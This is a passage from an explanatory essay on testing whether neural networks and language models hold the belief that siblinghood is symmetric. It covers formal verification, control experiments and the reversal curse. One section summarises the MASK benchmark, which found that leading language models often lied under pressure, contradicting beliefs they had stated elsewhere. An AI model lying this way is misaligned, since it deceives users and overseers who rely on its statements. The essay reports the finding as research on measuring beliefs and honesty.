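In the small network, a search can find a much larger gap than random sampling would. Suppose its photographs have 224 by 224 pixels with brightnesses between 0 and 1, and that every entry of K off the diagonal is plus or minus one millionth, with random signs. For two images of random static, the gap will typically be about 0.02. If x is completely white, the gap is a sum with one term for each pixel of y, and the tester can make y white wherever that makes the term positive and black everywhere else. Each term is tiny, but y has 50,176 pixels and the nonzero terms are all positive, so they add up to a gap of about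 9. A gap that large can move a probability from 0.99 in one order to about 0.01 in the other.

But neither image is a face, since one is blank and the other is black and white speckle. A search over all pixel arrays will tend to end up with images like these, because they far outnumber images of faces and the network has never been trained on them. The tester therefore has to keep the search within the input domain. A generator makes this easy, because the search adjusts z instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. With a detector, the search can reject any change that makes the detector stop classifying an image as a face.

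A search is more likely than sampling to find images that the detector gets wrong. Small changes to an image can drastically change a neural network's output, including a face detector's, so a search that rewards large gaps may find images that fool both the detector and the sibling network. Somebody should therefore look at the pairs that a search finds before counting them as violations. If the images do look like faces, anyone with access to the network can easily confirm the result by running the pair in both orders.

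A search doesn't measure how common violations are, because the pair it finds may be one that a camera would almost never produce. If it finds nothing, a better search might still find a violation. A good report on a network would therefore include both the violation rate in a sample of ordinary pairs and the largest gap that a serious search could find.

### Proving that no violations exist

Unlike the two methods above, formal verification can establish that a condition holds for infinitely many images, at least for small networks. A verifier is a program that takes a network's weights and a condition, and tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in a region or to find one that violates it.

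Most verifiers were built to check conditions on a single run, such as "every image in this region gets the label 'stop sign'". But no single score can violate symmetry. Boetius and Leue describe conditions that relate several runs of the same network as hyperproperties, a term from computer security. If two runs are enough to show a violation, as with symmetry, the condition is also called a 2-safety property. Checking symmetry takes two runs even in a small region around two known photographs, because nobody knows in advance what the score should be.

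A tester can turn a condition on two runs into a condition on one by making a second copy of the network with the same weights and joining the two copies into a single larger network. This is called self-composition. For the sibling network, it works as follows.

1. Feed (x, y) to the first copy and (y, x) to the second.
2. Add a final unit that computes d = s(x, y) − s(y, x).
3. Choose a region of images and a tolerance ε.
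4. Ask the verifier whether any x and y in the region make |d| greater than ε.

If the verifier finds such a pair, the pair violates the condition. If it proves that no such pair exists, the condition holds for every pair in the region, including pairs that nobody has photographed.

Boetius and Leue generalise this construction by adding two helper networks. The first generates the inputs to compare. The second takes those inputs and the resulting outputs and computes a number that is at least zero exactly when the condition holds. In the sibling case, the first helper turns (x, y) into the two pairs (x, y) and (y, x), and the second computes ε − |s(x, y) − s(y, x)|. Ordinary network components can do all of this, since |a| is the larger of a and −a. Any verifier that can handle the combined network can therefore check the hyperproperty. Boetius and Leue give similar constructions for several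 other conditions, such as an output never rising when a particular input rises, but they ran no experiments.

### How a verifier finds a proof

A verifier can't try infinitely many inputs, so it works with ranges. It starts with the range of possible values for each pixel, computes a range for each unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer until it has a range for d. If that range lies between −ε and ε, the proof is complete.

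The ranges are usually wider than they need to be, because the verifier's calculation leaves out some of the ways quantities depend on each other. For the small network with entries of one millionth, a verifier that adds up the largest possible contribution of every entry of K can prove only that the gap is at most about 2,500. Using the largest factor by which K can stretch a list of numbers lowers that limit to about 45. The search above found a gap of about 9, so the true maximum is between about 9 and 45. If the limit is too loose, the proof fails even when the network satisfies the condition.

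In larger networks, most of the difficulty comes from the nonlinear functions, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the verifier can show that a unit's input is always positive or always negative in the region, the unit is linear there and adds no difficulty. Otherwise, the verifier has to approximate the unit or consider the two cases separately, which is called branch and bound. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 20 undecided units can give about a million. With two copies of the network there may be 40 undecided units, which can give about a trillion cases.

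Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, reduce this burden by tracking the difference between corresponding units in the two copies. Suppose a unit's inputs in the two copies differ by Δ, which lies between −1 and 1. After each copy replaces negative numbers with zero, the difference must lie between 0 and Δ. An existing method approximates this range with two straight lines, which allow any difference between (Δ − 1)/2 and (Δ + 1)/2. When Δ is 0, the approximation allows a difference of up to 0.5 in either direction, although the true difference is 0. Fukuda and colleagues split the problem into the cases Δ < 0 and Δ > 0, and in each case straight lines describe the possible differences exactly.

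The program SABRE was tested on 817 problems involving networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small colour photographs and traffic signs. It solved more problems than methods that split individual units, and was faster. It can still raise false alarms, so a user has to run each reported violation through the network to check that it is real.

These experiments tested global robustness, which requires similar inputs to get similar outputs. This suits the method because the two copies start with nearly equal inputs. Swapping two photographs is harder, since (x, y) and (y, x) can be very different. If W₁ and W₂ are the first layer's weights for the first and second photographs, the difference after that layer's weighted sums is (W₁ − W₂)(x − y). This is small if the layer treats both photographs nearly the same way. But a network can also be symmetric because two of its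 units exchange values when the photographs are swapped. The difference at each unit would then be large even though the final scores were equal, and tracking the difference unit by unit would probably not help much.

### What size of network verifiers can handle

Boetius and Leue note that the tools available in 2017 could not verify global robustness, and that later work made it feasible. The published examples are still small. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues applied self-composition to networks with up to 50 units, which they had trained on tables of data about loan applicants, incomes, law students and criminal defendants. One of their conditions was fairness, which is similar to symmetry. It requires that changing a person's gender, age or ethnicity does not change the classification.

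Athavale and colleagues count different answers to two nearly identical inputs as a violation only if the network is confident about at least one of the inputs. They had to weaken the condition this way because a classifier has to change its answer somewhere, and two nearly identical inputs on either side of that boundary get different answers. Boetius and Leue likewise point out that if robustness requires all nearby inputs to get the same class, the network has to give every input the same class.

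For the loan network, the verifier proved fairness with respect to gender in 10 seconds and age in 11, at a confidence threshold of 0.5. For the network trained on criminal defendants, it found violations involving gender at every threshold tested. For ethnicity, it found a violation at a threshold of 0.99 in 26 seconds, but took 2 hours and 51 minutes to prove that there were none at 0.999. A proof can take much longer than finding a violation because it has to rule out every case.

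A confidence threshold would also help a symmetry test based on verdicts. If a network is only approximately symmetric, some pair will usually have one score just above 0 and the other just below. A strict proof that verdicts never flip will then fail, even though the flip may be unimportant. With a threshold of 0.9, a flip counts only if one of the scores is above 2.2 or below −2.2, so the two scores must differ by more than 2.2.

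Adding a face detector makes the combined network larger. Xie and colleagues used test networks and helper networks with between 10 and 105 hidden units each, and shrank most images to 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 pixels to keep the problems manageable. Of the 2,200 tasks, all but those in one setting finished within the 30-minute limit. By comparison, a pair of photographs at 224 by 224 pixels has 100,352 brightness values, and a modern face encoder has dozens of layers.

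A tester can get around this with many kinship verifiers because they are Siamese networks, which encode each photograph separately as a list of numbers. Swapping the photographs changes only the order in which the two lists reach the comparison stage, so the tester can verify that stage alone. If it gives the same score in both orders for every possible pair of lists, the whole network is symmetric for every possible pair of photographs. A failed proof is less conclusive, because the violation may involve lists that no face would produce. This shortcut doesn't work for networks that process the two faces jointly from the start.

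Verification tools are also becoming easier to use for this kind of problem. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The competition's original language for writing conditions could not express a condition on several runs of one network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a new version removes this restriction and that the competing tools could read most of the problems written in it. A tester can now state the symmetry condition directly instead of building the doubled network by hand, although this does not make the problem easier to solve.

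### Rounding errors and access to the weights

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If the tolerance is 0.1 and a pair has a gap of 0.10001, one computer may report a violation and another a pass. The competition had to deal with this because its organisers used to accept violations that met the stated conditions only approximately. One tool could prove that a condition held while another found a "violation" of it, and both could count as correct.

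In 2026 the organisers tightened the rules. The inputs of a claimed violation must now lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers compute the outputs themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the outputs fall short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the details of the computation. For a test of symmetry, it makes sense to choose a tolerance well above the rounding errors rather than require exactly equal scores from a verifier.

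Verification also needs the network's weights, because the verifier has to calculate what each unit can do. It therefore isn't a black-box test as the term is used here, even though the condition it proves concerns only inputs and outputs. Someone who can only send photographs to a network and read the scores can sample pairs and search for violations, but can't prove that there are none. The developer could run the proof and publish it, but outsiders would have to trust that the network in the proof is the one that answers their queries.

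## Controls for empty and mistaken passes

Sampling, searching and proof can each show that swapping two photographs leaves a network's score unchanged, but not why. The network may be ignoring the photographs, treating every relation as symmetric, or responding to lighting and background instead of faces. In all these cases its outputs satisfy the symmetry condition, but few people would say that it believes siblinghood is symmetric. A control is an additional test that such a network would fail and a competent judge of siblings would pass.

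### Passing without judging anything

If b and every entry of A are zero, the small network gives every pair a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. Swapping the photographs doesn't change the output, so the network passes the swap test at any tolerance, and a verifier could prove this almost instantly. If b is −1 and A is still zero, the network answers no to every pair and so satisfies the conditions on verdicts for all four family propositions, including transitivity and the rule that nobody is their own sibling.

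A network passes a transitivity test vacuously if its first two verdicts are never both yes, because transitivity constrains the third verdict only when they are. A tester should therefore count how often the "if" part of a condition held. If a network passed on 10,000 triples but answered yes to the first two questions on just 12 of them, only those 12 tested transitivity. This count needs no labels, but it doesn't catch a network that always answers yes, because then both the "if" part and the rest of the condition always hold.

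Both of these networks have scores that never vary, which is easier to spot than scores that barely vary. The two-pixel network used earlier to compare measures of agreement had score gaps of 0.2 and 0.6 for two pairs of images. Dividing every entry of A by 1,000 shrinks the gaps to 0.0002 and 0.0006, which would pass almost any tolerance, even though order matters as much as before relative to everything else the network computes.

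A simple remedy is to divide the average swap gap by the average difference between the scores of different pairs. In this example the average gap is 0.4. The two pairs' scores in the original order are 0.1 and 5.1, a difference of 5, so the ratio is 0.08. It is still 0.08 after the division by 1,000, because both quantities shrink by the same factor. For a constant network the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, as seems right for a network with nothing to test.

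Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to family. If every entry of A is the same positive number, the score depends only on how bright the two photographs are. This network is symmetric and its scores vary widely, but it has learned nothing about siblings. The main control for empty passes is therefore accuracy on the relation.

The symmetry condition doesn't require accuracy, so the test should add that requirement. The output condition replaced "x is y's sibling" with "s(x, y) is above 0", which is only justified if high scores correlate with being siblings. The test set should contain equal numbers of sibling pairs and stranger pairs, or the tester should report accuracy on each group separately. Otherwise, if only one pair in a hundred are siblings, a network that never scores a pair above 0 is right 99 per cent of the time.

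### Comparing faces for resemblance

Requiring a network only to do better than guessing is too weak a test, because it can pass by measuring how alike two faces look. On 500 independent pairs, guessing would score between about 46 and 54 per cent in 95 per cent of tests. The face-comparison baseline of Robinson and colleagues scored 57 per cent on brothers, which would therefore count as better than chance.

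It makes more sense to require the network to beat the similarity baseline. The best trained entry in the same comparison was right on 80 per cent of brothers, 80 per cent of sisters and 77 per cent of mixed pairs, well above the baseline, but it did worse than the baseline on grandfathers with grandsons (69 per cent against 71) and on grandmothers with grandsons (60 against 68). A tester should therefore compare each relation separately, because a good average can hide relations on which training added nothing.

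Psychologists have asked whether people judge kinship by resemblance alone. According to *Kin recognition signals in adult faces*, an earlier study of children's faces found that one group's similarity ratings almost perfectly predicted whether another group would judge the pairs to be siblings. The match was less close for adults. *Kin recognition and perceived facial similarity* (2020) reports that a larger age difference made people less likely to judge a pair to be siblings, whether or not they were related, but lowered similarity ratings only for real siblings. Unrelated pairs with a large age difference may therefore help to separate judgments of kinship from judgments of similarity. However, these experiments measured people, and a network's similarity score may respond to age differently.

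Two photographs of the same person provide a sharper control, because they get very high similarity scores but nobody is their own sibling. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Facial Kinship Verification* that researchers have overlooked whether such pairs count as kin, because their experiments assume two different people. They think a kinship verifier should be expected to accept these pairs, since it works by genetic similarity. Accepting them is therefore a mistake only if the output is supposed to mean "sibling" rather than "genetically close". Identical twins also complicate the control, because a network that accepts every pair of twins will probably accept many pairs of photographs of one person.

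Full siblinghood is transitive, so testing for transitivity can also reveal a network that only measures how similar two faces are. Suppose the encoder represents three faces as vectors at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, and the network answers yes when two faces have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Neighbouring faces have a similarity of 0.77, so both pairs get a yes, but the outer two have a similarity of 0.17 and get a no.

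### Treating every relation as symmetric

A network can be accurate about a symmetric relation and still have learned something much broader than its symmetry. The clearest example is in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (Kassner, Krojer and Schütze, 2020). The researchers trained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, from scratch on artificial facts. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, all represented by made-up symbols, so the researchers knew exactly which facts BERT had seen.

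The facts involved 5,000 entities and 500 relations. Half of the relations were symmetric, so whenever "e r f" was a fact, "f r e" was too. The other 250 linked entities at random. The researchers withheld a tenth of the reversed facts from training and then tested whether BERT could complete them. Given "f r", it could answer e only by combining the original fact from training with the symmetry of r.

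BERT completed the withheld facts with a precision of 98.40 per cent, but it had not learned which relations were symmetric. When the researchers took facts with random relations and asked for the reverse, BERT still gave the original subject in close to 100 per cent of cases, so it had learned to treat every relation as symmetric.

Kassner and colleagues acknowledge that this was an unfair test of BERT, because its training data contained no evidence that any relation was not symmetric. They therefore added relations with facts of the form "e r f" and "f r g", where g is different from e, so that the same entity appeared on both sides of a relation but never in a symmetric pair. BERT memorised these facts but still treated 85.15 per cent of the withheld ones as symmetric. Similarly, precision on inverse relations, such as "John loves soccer" and "soccer thrills John", fell from 87 to 17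 per cent when the training data included evidence against symmetry.

Kassner and colleagues used small models and datasets, and they warn that the finding may not hold with much more training data. This makes it poor evidence about current language models. But it does show that a model can perform almost perfectly on symmetric relations while completely failing to distinguish them from other relations.

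They also tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, after ordinary training on text. For "is the opposite of", 179 completions were consistent with symmetry and 71 were not. When they tried "is the same as" instead, the models often gave the same words, for instance completing "high is the same as" with "low". The models had apparently learned that opposites occur together, without learning much about what "opposite" means. This control tests whether the answers depend on the relation at all. It doesn't test whether a model can recognise a non-symmetric relation, because sameness is also symmetric.

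### A control relation for the sibling network

The sibling network needs a second output to score the control relation, "x is a parent of y". If that score also stays the same after swapping x and y, the network has made the same mistake as BERT.

Existing kinship verifiers don't provide this control, even though many handle parents and children. According to Wu and colleagues, developers usually make negative examples by pairing unrelated people at random. Training data made this way for fathers and sons contains no true pairs in the wrong order labeled "no", so the verifier learns something closer to "one of these people is the other's father", which is symmetric.

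The training data should therefore include each pair in both orders, labelled 1 when the parent comes first and 0 when the child does. Suppose the second output has its own table of weights B and works like the small network. For a parent x and child y, the training step for (x, y) raises B_ij by η(1 − p)xᵢyⱼ, where p is the current probability. The step for (y, x) lowers B_ji by ηp′xᵢyⱼ, where p′ is the probability in that order. The two entries move apart, whereas training on siblings in both orders moves the corresponding entries of A together. Some architectures give the same score in both orders whatever their weights, so no amount of training lets them pass the control.

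A network that passes the test may only be comparing ages, since the parent usually looks older. Families in the Wild contains photographs of people at different times in their lives, and Robinson and colleagues note that a pair may show a grandmother as a child and her grandson as an adult. Testing the network on pairs in which the parent looks younger than the child would show how much it relies on age.

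It is debatable whether an unspecific pass is a false pass. Someone who believes that all relations are symmetric does, by implication, believe that siblinghood is, and this satisfies the black-box definition, which covers only siblings. But the evidence supports a broader description of what the network has learned, namely that order never matters. If so, and someone adds an output for parents, it will probably be wrong about which person is the parent. This would not be a concern if the network had learned only that siblinghood is symmetric.

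### Faces cut from the same photograph

A network can also pass because it has learned a different symmetric relation that correlates with kinship in the data. Many kinship datasets contain faces cropped from family photographs. Two faces from one photograph share lighting, background, blur and colour, which are much easier to detect than family resemblance.

*From Same Photo* measures how much this matters. Three researchers at Oxford collected 24,827 group photographs by searching for terms such as "business meeting" and "school students", chosen so that the people were likely to be unrelated. They trained a network to judge whether two faces came from the same photograph. The positive examples were pairs of faces from one photograph, and the negative examples replaced one face in a pair with a face from another photograph. On new photographs, the network had an equal error rate of about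 7 per cent, meaning that it wrongly accepted about 7 per cent of the pairs from different photographs and wrongly rejected about 7 per cent of the pairs from the same photograph.

They then used this same-photograph network as a kinship verifier, with no training on families except to choose a cut-off using labelled pairs from each dataset. It was right on 90.2 per cent of pairs in KinFaceW-II, a popular set of parents and children, and 58.6 per cent in Families in the Wild. Guessing would give 50 per cent on the first and roughly the same on the second. The published kinship verifiers they compared averaged 82.0 per cent on KinFaceW-II, well below the network, and 67.2 per cent on Families in the Wild, well above it.

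A short formula explains the difference. Suppose half the test pairs are relatives, a fraction a of the relatives share a photograph, and a fraction c of the strangers do. A perfect same-photograph detector is then right on a fraction

(a + 1 − c) / 2

of the pairs. If strangers never share a photograph, an accuracy of 90.2 per cent corresponds to about 80 per cent of relatives sharing one, and 58.6 per cent corresponds to about 17 per cent. These are only rough figures, because the real detector makes mistakes and may respond to other things the photographs have in common.

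These experiments don't directly concern siblings, since KinFaceW-II contains none and the detailed results for Families in the Wild cover only parents and children. The researchers also didn't report results with the two faces swapped. Their network stacks the two encoded faces in order, so its architecture alone doesn't ensure equal scores for both orders. But "comes from the same photograph as" is a symmetric relation, so a network that detected it perfectly would pass the swap test even if it couldn't recognize siblings. It would even pass a test of transitivity, which a similarity measure can fail.

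An even simpler method is certain to pass the swap test. Bordallo Lopez, Boutellaa and Hadid (2016), in *Comments on the “Kinship Face in the Wild” Data Sets*, calculated the average colour of each image, ignoring lightness, and used the distance between the two averages as a kinship score. Swapping the images can't change this distance, because it is the same in both directions. Without any training or information about facial features, the method performed about as well as the best kinship verifiers on the two KinFaceW datasets. It would therefore also pass the accuracy control there, although it only compares colours. Bordallo Lopez and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using these datasets unless they have a compelling reason.

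The control tests relatives from different photographs and unrelated people from the same photograph, which breaks the link between kinship and sharing a photograph. A network that recognizes siblings should output yes for the relatives and no for the unrelated people, while one that detects shared photographs will do the opposite. The unrelated people can come from group pictures of colleagues or classmates. Families in the Wild often has several pictures of each person, which makes it easier to find relatives who don't share a photograph.

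*From Same Photo* recommends either removing the signal from kinship datasets or balancing it between relatives and strangers. Balancing means making a equal to c in the formula, which reduces the detector's accuracy to exactly 50 per cent. A real network may well use both family resemblance and shared lighting. Its accuracy will then drop only partway, and the size of the drop will be more informative than a pass or fail.

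### How far controls can narrow the proposition

Each control rules out one alternative explanation, but others remain. *From Same Photo* mentions age, gender and ancestry as further signals that kinship verifiers could use. For example, relatives usually share the same ancestry, while randomly paired strangers often don't. Like kinship, "has the same ancestry as" is symmetric. To control for this, a tester would need to pair strangers of the same ancestry.

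Testing more general propositions about siblinghood can catch some errors, but it can't show that a network identifies the right siblings. Symmetry, transitivity and the rule that nobody is their own sibling are all true of any relation that sorts people into groups and links different members of the same group. Being classmates satisfies them, for example, if each pupil has only one class. Suppose someone shuffled the people in a perfect sibling judge's answers, consistently replacing each person with another, so that its answer about Ann and Ben became its answer about two other people. The new answers would satisfy the same general conditions but be useless for finding siblings. Only a comparison with family records can distinguish the two judges.

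Controls can be more precise when the tester creates the images. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, generated pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either clean or fuzzy edges. They tested networks on minimal pairs, images that differ only in the feature that defines the class and whatever that feature directly changes. If a network's answer changes when only the shape does, the shape must be responsible.

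The networks were right about 98 per cent of the time. Lovering and Pavlick then gave each class its own colour, which appeared in 99 per cent of its training images, and tested the networks on images where colour no longer indicated the class. Networks pretrained on other images were still right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. When colour matched the class in every training image, they still classified by shape about half the time. Both shape and colour affected these networks' answers, so it would be misleading to say that they had learned only one of them.

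A tester can use part of this method for siblings, for instance by changing the background or lighting and leaving the faces alone. But no edit can change whether two people are siblings while leaving their appearance the same, because that depends on who their parents are. The network receives only photographs, so at best it can detect visible signs of kinship. "These two are siblings" and "these two look as siblings typically look" may describe its outputs equally well, and choosing between them requires a theory of what determines a belief's content.

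Lovering and Pavlick regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for having a concept. They also note a possible loophole where a network's behaviour responds to the right features but its internal concepts don't. Their other tests examine the network's internal activity, which controls on inputs and outputs can't do.

### Four networks under the same tests

The table compares four imaginary networks, using invented figures. Each network has one output for siblings and one for "x is a parent of y". The constant network always gives 0.5, which counts as a no. The similarity and same-photograph networks each give the same number for both outputs. The sibling judge is always right. Half the pairs in the ordinary test set are siblings and the rest are strangers. The two people share a photograph in 90 per cent of the sibling pairs and 10 per cent of the stranger pairs. The crossed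 set contains equal numbers of sibling pairs from different photographs and stranger pairs from the same photograph.

| Test | Constant | Similarity | Same photograph | Sibling judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling score stays the same after a swap | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sibling verdicts are transitive | Pass, vacuously | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Says no to two different photographs of one person | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
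| Accuracy on the ordinary set | 50% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the crossed set | 50% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| "Parent of" score changes after a swap | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Only the sibling judge passes the "parent of" test, because the other three networks make no separate judgment about parents. If the same-photograph network's second output compared ages, it would pass too. It would then match the sibling judge on every pass-or-fail test in the table, with 90 per cent accuracy on the ordinary set. Only the crossed set would show clearly that it was not detecting siblings.

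## Testing language models that can be asked directly

A tester can ask a language model whether siblinghood is symmetric, which isn't possible with the sibling network. The model takes in text, called the prompt, and outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. It answers a question by choosing one of these, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

If the model answers yes, it assents to the proposition. The black-box definition instead requires the model's answers about particular people to conform to the proposition. For any two people, the model should be equally likely to answer yes to "Is Ann Ben's sibling?" and "Is Ben Ann's sibling?" A model may also use the proposition in a task, for example by completing a family tree from a list that mentions each pair of siblings only once.

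A person who assents to a proposition this simple will nearly always conform to it and use it too, but a language model may not. Many texts state that siblinghood is symmetric, so a model can learn to answer the general question correctly without changing its answers about Ann and Ben. A model could also treat each pair the same way in both orders and still get the general question wrong, perhaps because its training text rarely applied the word "symmetric" to families.

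### Facts that models recall in only one order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models that learn "A is B" also learn "B is A". They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and gave existing models further training on sentences about them. One group of sentences always put the name first, and another the description. Each group had 30 facts, with 30 wordings of each fact. The researchers then asked the models about every fact in both orders.

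When the training facts put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time in answer to questions containing the description. When they put the name first, it gave the right description 50.0 per cent of the time, partly because an exact match is harder for a description than for a name. When the questions reversed the order used in training, its accuracy fell to 0.1 and 0.0 per cent respectively. In these reversed questions, the description didn't even make the right name detectably more probable than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help, and neither did a much larger dataset.

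Models such as GPT-4 could infer "B is A" when the sentence "A is B" was in the prompt, but not when they had only learned "A is B" in training. A test that supplies the facts and a test that relies on the model's memory can therefore give opposite results for the same model and the same proposition.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of a named parent, it answered correctly at least once in ten attempts for only 33 per cent of these pairs. GPT-4's developers may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

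GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Failing to name him is different from denying that he is her son, so these failures do not quite violate an output condition. The sibling network receives both photographs, so the closest equivalent would be to give GPT-4 both names and ask, yes or no, whether Cruise is Pfeiffer's son. A model could pass that test and still be unable to recall the second name from the first. Berglund and colleagues also point out that a model learns to predict what people would write, so it might have inferred a fact without outputting it.

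How a model is trained greatly affects how well it handles reversed facts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. But the BERT model that Kassner and colleagues trained on artificial facts reversed every relation, even those that weren't symmetric.

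A good test therefore needs both symmetric relations, such as "borders", and antisymmetric ones, such as "is part of". *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2025) presents such a test, with 400,000 examples covering 14 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each example pairs a sentence with a copy in which the two names are swapped, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. RoBERTa-Large, a model similar to BERT, was right 48.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

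After training on as few as 48 examples, the same model scored 100 per cent. However, the correct answer depends only on the relation, so the model could have succeeded just by learning which of 14 phrases are symmetric. Yuan and Vlachos completed the work in December 2023, and RoBERTa is older still, so neither their results nor the reversal curse should be assumed to hold for current models.

### Repeated and indirect questions

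A single answer from a language model is weak evidence of what it believes, because the model usually chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model always chooses the most probable next piece of text, and at 1 it samples according to the probabilities it has computed. The wording of the question can also change the answer.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure lying. A false answer is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes, so the researchers first needed a way to establish what the model believes.

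1. Choose a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent.
2. Ask the model about it three times in neutral wording.
3. If the answer is a yes or no, ask two further questions that bear on it indirectly.
4. Have another language model work out which answer each response implies.
5. Record a belief if the answers agree, and "no belief" if they conflict or the model doesn't know.

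The researchers then put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as writing publicity for a client, and compared its statement with the recorded belief. They avoided prompts containing supposed new evidence, because such evidence might change the belief instead of leading the model to contradict it.

A model that answers yes or no at random will give three matching answers a quarter of the time but five only one time in 16, so the two indirect questions make a lucky pass much less likely. They also test more than whether the model's output is stable, which may be all that three matching answers to a repeated question show. At a low temperature, a model will repeat almost any answer, including a sentence it has memorised. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) goes further and treats a belief as structured only if the model also answers questions about neighbouring facts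 consistently.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, but the models frequently contradicted their recorded beliefs under pressure. Among ten leading models at the time, the share of cases counted as lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. A model can therefore deny a proposition under pressure and still affirm it when asked neutrally in another conversation.

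The labels are imperfect. When the researchers classified 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic procedure 86.4 per cent of the time. They also asked GPT-4o after each statement whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its replies matched the procedure's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases.

### One number behind sixteen answers

MASK classifies a model as believing a proposition, disbelieving it or having no belief, so it doesn't record degrees of belief, such as a model being 70 per cent sure. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead infer a degree of belief from many different answers. They ask whether a single number, a latent belief, is enough to predict everything a model outputs about an uncertain event. The idea comes from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if attributing them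 to it predicts its actions well enough.

The tests covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains. In the first, the model received a patient's medical and personal details, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it received the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves, and had to assess whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

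The researchers gave the models 16 prompts about each of the 500 cases in each domain. In one prompt, the model had to give a numerical probability. In two, it had to choose from five options, such as a range from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it had to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The models answered each prompt separately, at a temperature of 1.

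The latent belief z is a number between 0 and 1 for each case. If a = 1 stands for a yes to one of the decision prompts, the model's chance of giving that answer must follow the formula

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(z) = log(z/(1 − z)). This reverses the sigmoid function, turning a probability back into log-odds. Each prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for all cases in a domain, and each case has its own z, which is the same for all prompts.

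The formula describes a decision with a fuzzy cut-off. The chance of a yes is 50 per cent when logit(z) = −α/β, and a larger β makes it change more sharply around that point. If β is 3 and α is 4.16, the cut-off is at z = 0.2, and the chance of a yes is about 8 per cent when z is 0.1 and 83 per cent when z is 0.3.

When the prompt asks for a probability, the model's answers vary randomly around z itself. This fixes the scale of z. Without it, a stretched or reversed z would give the same predictions, and there would be no reason to read 0.3 as a 30 per cent degree of belief.

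### Why the formula has to be simple

One number can encode any behaviour if the answers may depend on it in any way. In binary, a number between 0 and 1 is a string of zeros and ones after the point. The first digit could determine the answer to the first decision prompt, the second digit the answer to the second, and so on. Thirteen digits could reproduce any of the 8,192 possible patterns of answers, including random ones. D'Avila Garcez and Odense found the same problem with unrestricted encoding maps.

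Smolin and Wilder's formula doesn't allow z to carry separate instructions for separate prompts, because β is positive and raising z therefore makes a yes more likely on every decision prompt. A model that screened patients at moderate risk but not those at high risk would fit the formula badly, even if it did so consistently.

The researchers also used the formula to predict answers that they had not used to fit it. They estimated α and β from most of the cases and set aside about a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. Random answers would fail this test because the answers to some prompts would not help predict the rest.

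Two looser versions of the formula did not predict the answers noticeably better. One replaced the straight-line relationship between the logits with a curve that could bend but never decrease, and the other gave each case two latent numbers instead of one. In these domains, at least, the simple formula seems to miss little that a more flexible one could capture.

### Three ways to ask for the same decision

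Twelve of the 13 decision prompts came in sets of three, and the prompts in each set should lead to the same choice. For a given number r, one prompt was an instruction to act if the probability of the event was at least 1/(r + 1). Another offered a bet that would gain r points if the event happened and lose 1 point if it didn't. The third described missing the event as r times as bad as a false alarm.

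These prompts are equivalent for anyone who cares only about the average result. If the probability of the event is p, the bet gains pr − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). In the third prompt, the average loss is 1 − p from acting and pr from not acting, so acting loses less when p is above the same threshold. The table shows the right choice for each of the four values of r when p is 15 per cent.

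| r | Stated threshold | Bet | Cost of missing the event | Choice at 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | Gain 2 or lose 1 | 2 false alarms | No |
| 4 | 20% | Gain 4 or lose 1 | 4 false alarms | No |
| 9 | 10% | Gain 9 or lose 1 | 9 false alarms | Yes |
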